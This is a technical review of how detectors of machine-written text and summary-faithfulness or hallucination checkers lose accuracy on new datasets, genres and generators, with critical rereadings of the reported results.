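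The detector trained on peer reviews ranks new reviews perfectly but ranks MAGE's texts little better than chance. MAGE is hard for every detector trained on other data. The best of them on MAGE is OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, probably because MAGE includes text from generators of that period, as Shen and colleagues suggest. A detector trained on MAGE reaches 0.982, so the low scores in the MAGE column reflect poor transfer rather than an unlearnable task. Machine-written peer reviews, by contrast, are easy for all the fine-tuned detectors.

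A large and varied training set did not guarantee good transfer. MAGE has by far the most domains and generators, but the detector trained on MIRAGE's 1,000 texts scored higher than the one trained on MAGE on both IntelLabs (0.995 against 0.931) and FAID (0.920 against 0.718). One possible reason is that MIRAGE's training pairs match a text with its polished version, which has the same topic, so topic can't predict the label. The comparison is only suggestive, because Shen and colleagues ran each detector once and used a larger RoBERTa for MAGE and MIRAGE than for the other two datasets.

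The two measures can also rank the detectors differently. On FAID, the MIRAGE detector has the higher AUROC, but it catches only 4.2% of machine texts at the strict threshold, while the peer-review detector catches 34.0%. The MIRAGE detector ranks most pairs of texts correctly but gives a few human texts some of its highest scores, and the threshold has to be set above nearly all of those scores.

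FAID's test sets help separate the effect of genre from that of the generator. They use three labels (human, machine and mixed), and RoBERTa correctly labelled 93.7% of texts like those in its training data. Its accuracy was 92.7% on the same kinds of academic text by unseen generators, 72.7% on English-test essays by familiar generators and 67.7% on such essays by unseen generators. Changing the genre therefore lowered accuracy far more than changing the generator, although one would expect the opposite from Rosati's experiment with BLOOM. The results may differ because FAID's unseen generators (Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) write much like the four families of modern chat models in its training data, whereas SynSciPass had no model similar to BLOOM.

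### Changing only the topic

Shen and colleagues isolated the effect of topic in MAGE by training a detector on nine of its domains and testing it on the tenth, with the same pool of generators throughout. Averaged over the ten domains, the AUROC was 0.934 and the detector caught 58.8% of machine texts at the strict threshold. On MAGE's standard test, where every domain also appears in the training data, the figures were 0.982 and 80.1%.

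The AUROC does not show which errors the detector made or how confident it was in them. The detector gave 99.4% of the texts a machine probability of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, and only 69% of these confident predictions were right. Nearly all of the confident errors were on human texts, since 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts (60.4%) had a machine probability of at least 0.95. The detector rarely mistook machine writing for human. It may have learned what human writing looks like in nine domains and classified anything else as machine-written, although Shen and colleagues did not test this.

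The AUROC stays high because most machine texts score even higher than the human texts. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector would wrongly flag at least 60% of human texts. A user with a sample of human texts from the new domain could raise the threshold until the detector flagged only 1% of them, and it would still catch more than half of the machine texts. The formatting tests on public detectors pointed to missed machine text as the main risk, so which error is more common depends on the detector and on what has changed.

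### Pooling datasets and adapting to a new one

Training on more datasets is the obvious remedy. Shen and colleagues pooled three of the benchmarks for training, removed texts that overlapped with the test data, and tested on the fourth. The table compares their best pooled detector with the best of the three detectors that were each trained on one benchmark.

| AUROC on the held-out benchmark | Best pooled detector | Best single-benchmark detector |
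|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| MAGE | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| FAID | 0.828 | 0.920 |
| MIRAGE | 0.868 | 0.828 |

Pooling made almost no difference on two benchmarks, helped on one and hurt on another. The comparison slightly favours the single detectors, because nobody would know in advance which one to choose. Still, the pooled detector remained close to chance on MAGE.

Their other approach uses a few labelled texts from the new domain. It relies on LoRA, which freezes the encoder and trains small added matrices, here about 0.7% of the model's parameters. Before the new domain appears, a procedure called first-order MAML looks for starting values that adapt quickly:

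1. It picks some of the training domains and takes 10 human and 10 machine texts from each.
2. Starting from the shared values, it makes three small updates on those texts, separately for each domain.
3. It measures the error of each adapted version on further texts from the same domain.
4. It adjusts the shared starting values to reduce that error, and repeats the process 2,000 times.

For a new domain, the detector starts from these values and makes the same three updates on 10 texts per class. Shen and colleagues then combined the adapted detector's score, p_a, with the original detector's score, p_o:

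p = w·p_o + (1 − w)·p_a, where w = 2·|p_o − 0.5|

The weight w is close to 1 when the original detector is confident. The table gives the share of machine texts detected at the strict threshold for each held-out domain of MAGE.

| Held-out domain | Original | Adapted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate posts (CMV) | 0.866 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| Reddit explanations (ELI5) | 0.662 | 0.484 | 0.636 |
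| Everyday events (HellaSwag) | 0.602 | 0.584 | 0.660 |
| Very short stories (ROCStories) | 0.374 | 0.446 | 0.532 |
| Scientific text (SciGen) | 0.720 | 0.694 | 0.768 |
| Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) | 0.692 | 0.720 | 0.788 |
| News (TLDR) | 0.626 | 0.718 | 0.750 |
| Fiction (WritingPrompts) | 0.552 | 0.738 | 0.832 |
| News (XSum) | 0.274 | 0.448 | 0.420 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.508 | 0.548 | 0.624 |
| Average | 0.588 | 0.625 | 0.690 |

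The adapted detector was better than the original on average but worse in three of the ten domains. The combination beat the original in nine. Shen and colleagues write that it did so in all ten, but the score for Reddit explanations fell. On average, the combination recovered about half of the loss relative to MAGE's standard test. That figure may be slightly high, since Shen and colleagues chose this formula as the best of several they tried. Results for single domains are also noisy, because a test set has at most 500 human texts and the threshold depends on the five or so that score highest.

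Combining the original and adapted detectors' scores improves the ranking of texts but doesn't correct the confident errors. If the original score is 0.95 and its weight w is 0.9, the combined score can't fall below 0.855, whatever the adapted detector predicts. At a cut-off of 0.5, all 3,019 wrongly flagged human texts would still count as machine-written. Users would need human texts from the new domain to set a better cut-off.

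It is also unclear how much the detector learns from the new texts. In a transfer from MAGE to the ChatGPT dataset HC3, results were practically the same with 5, 10, 20 or 50 examples per class. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the starting values. Testing the detector without any examples from the new domain would show whether users need to label any. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled target data had a much larger effect on FAID. After further training on the validation sets for the new essays, its accuracy rose from 72.7% to 91.5% with familiar generators and from 67.7% to 88.2% with unseen ones.

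### Tests with better results

Detectors have done far better in some multi-domain tests. In the 2025 contest on the RAID benchmark, which Dugan and colleagues organised, the winning detector identified 99.4% of machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate. It identified at least 98.3% in each of the eight domains, including poetry and news. The winning team, Leidos, used a small version of RoBERTa and a simple method.

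Unlike the tests above, the contest included all eight domains and all 11 generators in the training data, so only the individual documents were new. The organisers also set a separate threshold for each detector in each domain, based on the human texts in that domain. A detector could therefore give all the human poems high scores without penalty, provided the machine poems scored higher still. This removes the failure that Shen and colleagues found. Two entries from a team that had not trained on RAID caught only 57.1% and 56.5% of machine texts. Binoculars, which needs no fine-tuning, caught 79.0% and had some of the most even results across domains.

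In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) did change the dataset, and some detectors still transferred well. They used HC3 and a second corpus, ELI5, which pairs answers from a Reddit forum with answers by Mistral-7B. Within each corpus, they matched human and machine answers by length so that detectors could not use length as a shortcut. The table gives AUROC and accuracy.

| Trained on → tested on | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
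|---|---|---|
| HC3 → HC3 | 0.999 / 0.968 | 0.991 / 0.889 |
| HC3 → ELI5 | 0.974 / 0.797 | 0.876 / 0.573 |
| ELI5 → ELI5 | 1.000 / 0.965 | 0.953 / 0.779 |
| ELI5 → HC3 | 0.966 / 0.905 | 0.889 / 0.775 |

RoBERTa's AUROC never falls below 0.966. However, 16,153 of the 23,363 question-and-answer pairs in HC3 (about 69%) come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so for these pairs the human source stays the same and the data differ mainly in the change from ChatGPT to Mistral. This shift is much easier to handle than one from peer reviews to short stories. HC3's machine texts also seem easy to detect in general. Shen and colleagues' MAGE detector detected 89.6% of them at the strict threshold, a higher share than on MAGE's own test set.

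On ELI5, the HC3-trained RoBERTa classified only 79.7% of texts correctly. It gave human answers an average probability of 0.41 of being machine-written, up from 0.06 on HC3. DeBERTa's average for human answers was 0.85. Both detectors erred towards calling human text machine-written, as Shen and colleagues' detector did, and DeBERTa's errors were more extreme than RoBERTa's.

Baidya and colleagues attribute DeBERTa's collapse to HC3's formal register, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that HC3 consists mostly of Reddit answers. The cause may be DeBERTa's training run rather than its architecture, since the run needed several workarounds for numerical problems and the model was also the weakest of their five encoders on familiar data. On answers to ELI5 questions by five unseen generators, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.61. In another test with 200 unaltered machine answers from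 ELI5, its AUROC was only 0.525, compared with 0.876 in the main results. When a detector gives nearly all texts a score close to 1, the AUROC depends on tiny differences between scores and may be unstable.

Scores on familiar data did not predict which detectors would work well on new data. A small convolutional network, which mainly learns short word sequences, matched RoBERTa on HC3 with an AUROC of 0.9995, but its AUROC fell to 0.830 on ELI5.

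### Contests with unfamiliar test data

In another 2025 contest, the baseline detector lost accuracy when the organisers did not represent the test data in training. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*, Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025) merged HC3, MAGE and a third collection into more than 600,000 English training texts. Their RoBERTa baseline was 96.2% accurate on held-out texts from the same mixture but 74.9% accurate on the final test set. Only 14 of the 36 entries had a higher macro-F1 than the baseline, and the winner was 83.1% accurate.

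The loss was larger on texts less like the training data. The baseline scored 92.2% on peer reviews, a genre in the training data, but 63.4% on essays from an English-language exam, even though the training data included student essays. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because native speakers wrote the training essays, while second-language learners wrote the exam essays.

Two features of the contest data make its scores harder to interpret. The set teams used to check their detectors during development took all its human texts from RAID and all its machine texts from another collection, so a detector could do well there by recognising the source. In the final test, the two lowest-ranked teams had the best accuracy on a subset called MixSet, 80.8% and 82.3%, which surprised Wang and colleagues. Those teams probably labelled almost every text as machine-written. Labelling every text that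 way would give 82.8% accuracy, because 2,886 of the 3,486 texts in MixSet are machine-written.

### Machine-written summaries

Direct evidence on summaries is scarce. The clearest comes from the multilingual half of the same contest, where 13,600 of the test texts were summaries in Russian and Arabic. The summaries in the training data were all in English. The baseline was XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa.

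| Accuracy, % | All texts | Question answering | Wikipedia | News | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.8 | 94.1 | 85.2 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Contest winner | 79.6 | 98.9 | 80.2 | 65.1 | 70.0 |
| Best on summaries (ranked sixth) | 74.5 | 95.1 | 79.6 | 59.8 | 82.8 |

The baseline did worst on summaries. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that machine-written summaries are hard to distinguish from human ones, but the language is an equally plausible cause. Across all genres, the baseline was only 55.3% accurate on Russian texts and 68.4% on Arabic ones. Its training data included summaries and texts in both languages, but no Russian or Arabic summaries. Some of the generators were probably also missing from the training data. A test on English summaries by the same generators would separate these explanations. The sixth-ranked team scored 82.8% on the summaries, which shows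 that they could be detected.

MAGE's hardest held-out domain was XSum, where the original detector had an AUROC of 0.825 and caught 27.4% of machine texts. This evidence is less certain because XSum contains both news articles and their one-sentence summaries, and Shen and colleagues do not specify which MAGE uses.

Detectors work better on scientific abstracts when their training data includes abstracts. The RAID winner detected 99.9% of machine-written abstracts after training on similar ones, although differences in formatting may have helped. Detectors trained only on abstracts did poorly on other genres.

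### Which differences predict the loss

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) collected arXiv abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions, and had seven models write a counterpart to each text with six kinds of prompt. They asked the models to match the length of the human texts, and removed stock openings, headings, lists and unusual spacing. Their cross-dataset test keeps the generator and prompt type fixed, so the genre is the main thing that changes.

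Detectors were almost perfect on data similar to their training data. The accuracy of those trained on abstracts fell as low as 57% on news, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news. Changing the prompt had less effect. Of the prompts tested, one with three human-written examples lowered accuracy the most, to between 80% and 89%. Xia and colleagues had cleaned the formatting, so these results show that a detector can fail on a new genre even without an obvious formatting artefact.

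To find out why, they measured 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense, pronouns and readability. For each feature f, they took the difference between its average in human and machine texts and calculated how far that difference changed from training to test:

Δ_f = (f_human − f_machine) in training − (f_human − f_machine) in test

Measuring this makes sense because a feature is a reliable cue only if it separates human from machine text in the same way in both datasets. Abstracts contain more passive verbs than news, but that difference does not matter by itself. Xia and colleagues then correlated Δ_f with accuracy.

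For transfer between datasets, passive voice had the strongest correlation with accuracy, at 0.296 for DeBERTa and 0.287 for RoBERTa. The researchers call this moderate, but it is low on the scale they adopt and corresponds to less than 9% of the variation in accuracy. No feature remained significant after they corrected for the number of features tested. For transfer between generators, between 15 and 28 features remained significant under the strictest correction, including past tense for DeBERTa and the pronoun "it" for RoBERTa.

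The formula may partly explain the weak result for datasets. The sign of Δ_f reverses when the training and test sets are swapped. If a large difference in passive voice hurt transfer equally in both directions, the two effects would cancel and the correlation would be zero. The method can therefore find features that explain why transfer from abstracts to news is harder than from news to abstracts, but not features that make both directions hard. Correlating accuracy with the absolute value of Δ_f would test for those.

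Overall distance between texts was not a good predictor of lost accuracy either. Baidya and colleagues measured how far the output of five unseen generators was from ChatGPT's in an encoder's vector space and compared this distance with the loss in AUROC. All six correlations were negative, between −0.30 and −0.44, but only one was statistically significant. The two Qwen models were closest to ChatGPT by some of the measures and tended to cause the largest losses. The losses on HC3 were at most 0.085, too small to establish that similar generators are harder to detect. Still, these results give a developer little reason to assume that a detector will work on new text because the text resembles its training data.

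## Cross-dataset tests of summary-faithfulness checkers

Developers often train a faithfulness checker on artificial errors and test it on errors that summarisers really made, so the checker has to transfer to a new kind of error even on its own benchmark. Another dataset can also differ in news outlet, in the systems that wrote the summaries and in how annotators defined an error. Any of these differences can lower the checker's score, and some of the best-known failures have little to do with the outlet.

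### FactCC on other test sets

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained the original FactCC by fine-tuning BERT on 1,003,355 rule-made examples from CNN/DailyMail articles. They tested it on 503 sentences that they had labelled themselves, all written by ten summarisation systems. Its balanced accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 51.5% for a BERT model trained on general inference data and 52.1% for one trained on fact-checking data. Guessing gives 50%. The comparison slightly favours FactCC because its developers picked the best version of the model using 931 labelled sentences of the same kind. Most of its mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people notice easily but which are hard to produce with a rule.

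Two years later, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test in *SummaC*, applying eight checkers to the six human-labelled datasets in their benchmark and choosing a new threshold for each dataset. The table gives balanced accuracy for FactCC, for a RoBERTa model trained only on general inference data, and for SummaC-Conv, their own checker.

| Test set | Articles | FactCC | Inference model | SummaC-Conv |
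|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | CNN/DailyMail | 75.9 | 61.3 | 89.5 |
| CoGenSumm | CNN/DailyMail | 63.1 | 57.6 | 64.7 |
| Polytope | CNN/DailyMail | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.7 |
| SummEval | CNN/DailyMail | 60.1 | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| FRANK | Both | 59.4 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| XSumFaith | XSum | 57.6 | 57.5 | 66.4 |

FactCC did worst on XSum, which fits the observation in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) that FactCC cannot correctly classify highly abstractive summaries. But it scored only 60% to 63% on three other sets of CNN/DailyMail summaries, although it had trained on articles from those outlets, so most of its drop in performance has some cause other than the change of outlet.

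Some of the loss may come from the labels. For SummEval, Laban and colleagues counted a summary as consistent only if every annotator gave it the top mark. In Polytope, 6.6% of summaries count as consistent, compared with 90.6% in SummEval. Polytope was hard for all eight checkers, and the best scored 70.3%.

Training on a million synthetic examples put FactCC 14.6 points ahead of the general inference model on FactCC's own test set, but FactCC was one point behind on average on the other five sets. On XSumFaith, a simple rule that looks for names missing from the article scored 63.3%, higher than FactCC, so a better score was possible.

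*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compared the errors in such training data with those of real summarisers. In 100 XSum summaries by the BART model, 60% of the errors introduced content absent from the article. Only 14% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries in FactCC's validation set contained any error, and most of these errors distorted something in the article, often because the summariser had shortened a sentence or merged two. For example, one summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. FactCC's rules rarely produce errors like this.

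Goyal and Durrett also report that checkers trained on human-labelled XSum summaries did not transfer to CNN/DailyMail. So training on real errors instead of synthetic ones is not enough for a checker to transfer if the summarisers in the new data make different kinds of mistakes.

### A failure caused by input length

The poor result for general inference models in the FactCC paper looked like a failure to transfer from inference to summaries. Laban and colleagues traced much of it to the length of the input. Inference datasets pair one sentence with another, whereas earlier researchers had given the models a whole article. SummaC works on sentence pairs instead:

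1. It splits the article into M sentences and the summary into N.
2. An inference model estimates, for each of the M × N pairs, the probability that the article sentence entails the summary sentence.
3. For each summary sentence, the simpler version, SummaC-ZS, keeps the highest of these probabilities.
4. It averages the N results into a score for the summary.

This change raised the average balanced accuracy of a model trained on MNLI, a standard inference dataset, from 56.4% to 70.3% without any training on summaries. When Laban and colleagues added a second inference dataset, VitaminC, to the training data, the model scored 72.1% with either kind of input, so the right training data can also fix the problem. A drop on new data can therefore come from a mismatch in input format rather than from a shortcut.

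SummaC-Conv replaces the highest probability with a small learned layer that uses the whole distribution of probabilities for each summary sentence. Training on 10,000 of FactCC's synthetic examples changes only 50 weights and leaves the inference model fixed. The learned layer improved accuracy over SummaC-ZS by 5.7 points on FactCC's test set. The benefit extended unevenly to the other five test sets, where accuracy rose by an average of 1.7 points, with a gain of 8.0 points on XSumFaith and a loss of 5.7 points on CoGenSumm.

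### Newer summarisers

Pooled benchmarks soon made testing on several datasets normal. TRUE, released in 2022, extended the idea beyond summaries to tasks such as dialogue and fact verification. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, pooled nine datasets of news summaries into AggreFact and divided them by the age of the summariser. The oldest group includes pointer-generator networks, which predate the Transformer, and the newest consists of fine-tuned models such as BART, T5 and PEGASUS. A revised version of the paper also tests ChatGPT with four prompts from other researchers. These are the results for CNN/DailyMail:

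| Balanced accuracy, % | Oldest summarisers | Newest summarisers |
|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 70.3 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 63.3 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 63.7 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 66.2 |
| ChatGPT, score from 1 to 5 | 71.2 | 55.8 |
| ChatGPT, score from 0 to 100 | 71.0 | 48.0 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning first | 66.7 | 49.7 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the five trained checkers lost an average of 10 points between the oldest and newest summarisers. Subtler errors in the newer summaries are a more likely cause than the checkers' training on old ones, since ChatGPT lost an average of 16 points without any such fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues point out that the old summaries contain obvious faults such as repetition. About 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries come from the oldest group, so an overall average mostly measures performance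 on systems that few people still use. On XSum there was no such decline, and the trained checkers mostly did best on the newest summarisers.

The XSum results support Goyal and Durrett's finding about human labels. DAE, which was trained on labelled XSum summaries, scored 70.2% on the newest XSum summaries when each checker used a single threshold. This was significantly better than every other checker, and the runner-up scored 65.0%. DAE came third on CNN/DailyMail.

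Thresholds do not transfer well either. For every checker, the best threshold was higher on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum, because XSum summaries tend to get low scores even when they are faithful. Using a checker's CNN/DailyMail threshold on XSum would reject too many faithful summaries. The choice of threshold also affects how the checkers rank: on the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, SummaC-Conv came first when each dataset had its own threshold, but QuestEval came first when a single threshold was used for all datasets.

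When Tang and colleagues pooled the datasets, they also found 100 summaries that two datasets had labelled differently, and they resolved each conflict by hand. Of these summaries, 98 were in both FRANK and XSumFaith. A checker that had learned one dataset's labels perfectly would have been marked wrong on those summaries in the other.

In these tests, ChatGPT never beat the best trained checker on the newest summaries. By 2025, larger prompted models were outperforming trained checkers, and Seo and colleagues found that o1 did better than the fine-tuned MiniCheck 7B. All the summaries in SummaC and AggreFact come from CNN/DailyMail or XSum, so these benchmarks don't test either kind of checker outside news. The evidence from medicine and science concerns claims, answers and peer reviews, so it is only indirectly relevant to clinical, legal or scientific summaries.

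### From HaluEval to biomedical claims

The largest drop occurred between HaluEval, whose false examples ChatGPT wrote, and SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with evidence from research abstracts. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas fine-tuned DeBERTa on 21,000 HaluEval examples, divided among question answering, dialogue and summaries. On held-out examples, it had an AUROC of 0.977 overall and 0.988 on summaries, where they report an F1 of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.94. (These last two figures are incompatible if half of the summaries are faithful, as in the full dataset. An accuracy of 0.94 would then allow an F1 of at most 0.943.)

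Chundru and Biswas then ran the same classifier on 106 claims from SciFact, counting contradicted claims as hallucinated and supported ones as faithful. They also trained three classifiers on 484 other SciFact examples. One of the classifiers was PubMedBERT, an encoder pretrained on biomedical papers. The first two rows of the table show the scores a classifier would get by giving every claim the same label.

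| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything labelled hallucinated | 0.349 | 0.517 | 0.500 |
| Everything labelled faithful | 0.651 | 0 | 0.500 |
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval | 0.349 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa trained on SciFact | 0.604 | 0.488 | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval, then SciFact | 0.472 | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT trained on SciFact | 0.764 | 0.627 | 0.808 |

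The HaluEval classifier's accuracy and F1 are the same, to three decimal places, as if it had labelled every claim hallucinated. Because 37 of the 106 claims are contradicted, this would give an accuracy of 37/106 = 0.349 and an F1 of 2 × 37 / (106 + 37) = 0.517. The classifier's F1 therefore reflects no skill. Chundru and Biswas note that the classifier labelled nearly all the claims hallucinated, but still describe its F1 and AUROC as "barely above chance".

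The AUROC of 0.515 is more informative. The classifier ranked contradicted claims hardly any higher than supported ones, so a new threshold would not fix it. Some detectors of machine-written text, by contrast, still ranked texts well on new data and needed only a different threshold. The test set is small, with 37 claims in one class and 69 in the other, so a 95% interval around the AUROC runs from about 0.40 to 0.63.

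It is unclear how much of the fall from 0.977 is due to HaluEval's biases. DeBERTa trained on SciFact reached only 0.582, and measured against that score the target drop is 0.07. But SciFact's 484 training examples were probably too few for DeBERTa to learn the task. When Chundru and Biswas trained it on 2,100 HaluEval examples, it also failed on HaluEval, with an F1 of 0.01. PubMedBERT learned more from the same SciFact data, and measured against its score the target drop is 0.29.

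Judging by its figures, PubMedBERT caught 21 of the 37 contradicted claims and wrongly flagged 9 of the 69 supported ones. It was the only one of the three retrained classifiers with a higher accuracy than labelling everything faithful. Its AUROC has a 95% interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.90, so its lead over DeBERTa is probably real. Chundru and Biswas conclude that the pretraining text matters more than the fine-tuning data. That is plausible, but PubMedBERT also differs from DeBERTa in architecture, and there are too few results to separate the two effects. They also rank training on HaluEval and then SciFact above training on SciFact alone, but the AUROCs of 0.610 and 0.582 are too close to support that ranking, and the accuracies are in the opposite order.

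### Does the HaluEval classifier read the source?

Chundru and Biswas argue that their classifier performs "genuine entailment reasoning" and does not exploit surface patterns. As evidence, they reran the same trained classifier on the test examples with the source text removed.

| F1 on HaluEval | With source | Without source |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
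| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| All three tasks | 0.91 | 0.82 |

For question answering, the test contradicts their conclusion, because the classifier did almost as well without the text that is supposed to determine the label. Chundru and Biswas suggest that false answers contain implausible names or numbers. The large difference in length between HaluEval's true and false answers is another likely cue.

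For summaries, the drop to 0.73 shows that removing the article changes many of the classifier's decisions, but not why. The classifier was never trained on inputs without a source, so it may have handled the unfamiliar format badly. If it labelled every summary hallucinated, its F1 on balanced data would be 0.67, not far below 0.73. AUROC would show whether it could still rank hallucinated summaries above faithful ones, but Chundru and Biswas report only F1 for this test.

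A proper partial-input baseline would retrain the classifier on summaries without their articles, as Feng and colleagues did with inference data. The retrained classifier could learn to use all the cues in the summary, including some the original classifier did not need. The dataset would be badly biased if the retrained classifier scored close to 0.96, but if its score stayed near 0.73, most of the original performance would have to come from the article.

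Even with that result, the classifier could still be using a shortcut that draws on both texts, such as word overlap. There is weak evidence that one exists. Chundru and Biswas measured how similar each response was to its source and found that this similarity alone had an AUROC of about 0.38. Reversing the score gives 0.62, so similarity carries some information about the label, although they call it nearly random. One test for reasoning would be to change only the fact in the article that determines the label, leaving almost all the overlap intact. A classifier that checks the fact should reverse its decision.

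A biased checker can also distort the evaluation of other systems. Chundru and Biswas trained a small text generator to prefer HaluEval's true answers to its false ones and used their classifier to score its output. The estimated hallucination rate fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. The generator may have become more faithful, but it learned from the same pairs as the classifier, so it may only have adopted the style of HaluEval's true answers, such as their brevity. Chundru and Biswas acknowledge the shared data. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require human labels for a sample of the output.

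### Transfer between MedHallu and HaluEval

In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in both directions between HaluEval and MedHallu, a set of true and false answers to medical questions. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a generative model that gives its verdict in words, with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The table compares the trained model's accuracy with that of the untrained model and GPT-4o.

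| Training data | MedHallu | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 0.732 |
| MedHallu | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| HaluEval | 0.644 | 0.793 |
| Both | 0.782 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.772 | 0.867 |

Pandit and colleagues describe the transfer as poor in both directions, but the two directions differ when compared with the untrained model. Training on HaluEval raised accuracy on MedHallu by 8 points, so some of what the model learned carried over. Training on MedHallu lowered accuracy on HaluEval by 14 points, which means the model lost some of the ability it had before training.

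Training on both datasets preserved nearly all the benefit on MedHallu and more than half the benefit on HaluEval, but it added little elsewhere. On three other question-answering datasets, the model's average accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 54.6% for the untrained model. The gain was smallest on PubMedQA, at 2.5 points, even though MedHallu's questions come from that dataset. On HaluEval, GPT-4o scored 10 points higher than the model trained on both datasets, and on MedHallu it scored one point lower.

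### Detectors that use internal states

Detectors that use a language model's internal states instead of its text might avoid biases in wording, but they can also fail on new data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on answers that the same model, Llama-2 7B, gave to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The AUROC was 0.52 for ReDeEP, 0.51 for logistic regression and 0.55 for SAPLMA, where 0.5 is chance. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that no method transferred consistently. Part of the loss may be due to a change in who labelled the data, since human annotators labelled RAGTruth and a larger Llama model labelled the SQuAD answers.

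Changing only the training task within RAGTruth had a similar effect. On summaries, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.60 after training on summaries, 0.53 after training on question answering and 0.45 after training on descriptions of structured data. The drops are modest because even the highest score was close to chance (0.50). Tuning a few settings can also fit a detector to one dataset. ReDeEP learns no weights from the labels, but users must tune a few settings. On another dataset, Dolly, its AUROC was 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

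### Genuine errors in peer reviews

Synthetic training data gave much better results in *HalluPeer* by Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), which concerns false statements in reviews of machine-learning papers. Checking a review resembles checking a summary, since both describe a longer document, but a review also contains opinions that a detector has to ignore. Lin and colleagues built their data from human-written reviews for two conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS:

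1. They drew up a list of 205 specific types of error, such as replacing the year of a citation.
2. For each sentence in a review, a language model selected types of error that would fit it naturally.
3. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, rewrote the sentence to include the error but keep its style.
4. A check by a language model removed rewrites that had the same meaning as the original.

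They then fine-tuned three Qwen models to detect the errors. The largest, also Qwen3-32B, had an F1 of 0.90 on whole NeurIPS reviews and 0.91 on single sentences. Four existing checkers, trained on other kinds of text, classified only 51% to 52% of the reviews correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on one conference and tested it on the other, its F1 stayed between 0.86 and 0.93. When Mistral or Llama, rather than Qwen, inserted the errors in the test data, F1 fell by at most two points and sometimes rose, so the detector had not just learned patterns specific to Qwen's writing. It could still have learned traces common to any sentence that a language model has rewritten, because all three generators followed the same instructions and edited the same kind of human text.

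Human errors have no such traces, so they make a better test. Two experts read 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews alongside the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 reviews with false statements. The fine-tuned detectors were trained only on synthetic errors in ICLR reviews.

| Detector | Errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
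| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 (23.1%) | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 (34.0%) | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

GPT-OSS-120B without fine-tuning and the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B both found all 20 errors. Fine-tuning on the synthetic data raised Qwen3-32B's detections from 19 to 20 and reduced its false alarms by 85. Both Qwen models found more errors and raised fewer false alarms after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did more than shift their decision thresholds. Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate. A detector that finds all 20 could have a true detection rate as low as 83%, which is below the 85% that Claude Opus 4.7 achieved.

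The false alarms matter more in practice because errors are rare. An editor using the fine-tuned detector would have to read 272 reviews to find the 20 with errors. Lin and colleagues suggest using it as a first filter, with a person or a stronger model then checking the reviews it flags. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 20 reviews and was right about 17, missing three errors. The filter is therefore worthwhile mainly if those misses are unacceptable or running Claude on every review costs too much.

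The fine-tuned detector also appears to have had a higher false-alarm rate on real data. Its scores on synthetic NeurIPS reviews imply that it flagged about 13% of the unaltered ones, compared with 22.1% in the later test. Lin and colleagues built the synthetic set from reviews that agreed with the final assessment of the paper, which may have made the unaltered reviews easier to recognise as correct. But the two tests may have differed in other ways too, because GPT-OSS-120B's false-alarm rate fell from about 82% to 33%.

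Some features of HalluPeer's design probably helped. Its errors are far more varied than FactCC's, and each altered sentence has an original from the same review, so neither the topic nor the reviewer's style can predict the label. The model is also much larger than the encoders used for FactCC and HaluEval, and it could already find most of the genuine errors. The genre and field of research stayed the same when the errors changed from synthetic to genuine, which makes the test closer to FactCC's original one, on real CNN/DailyMail summaries, than to the move from HaluEval to biomedical claims.

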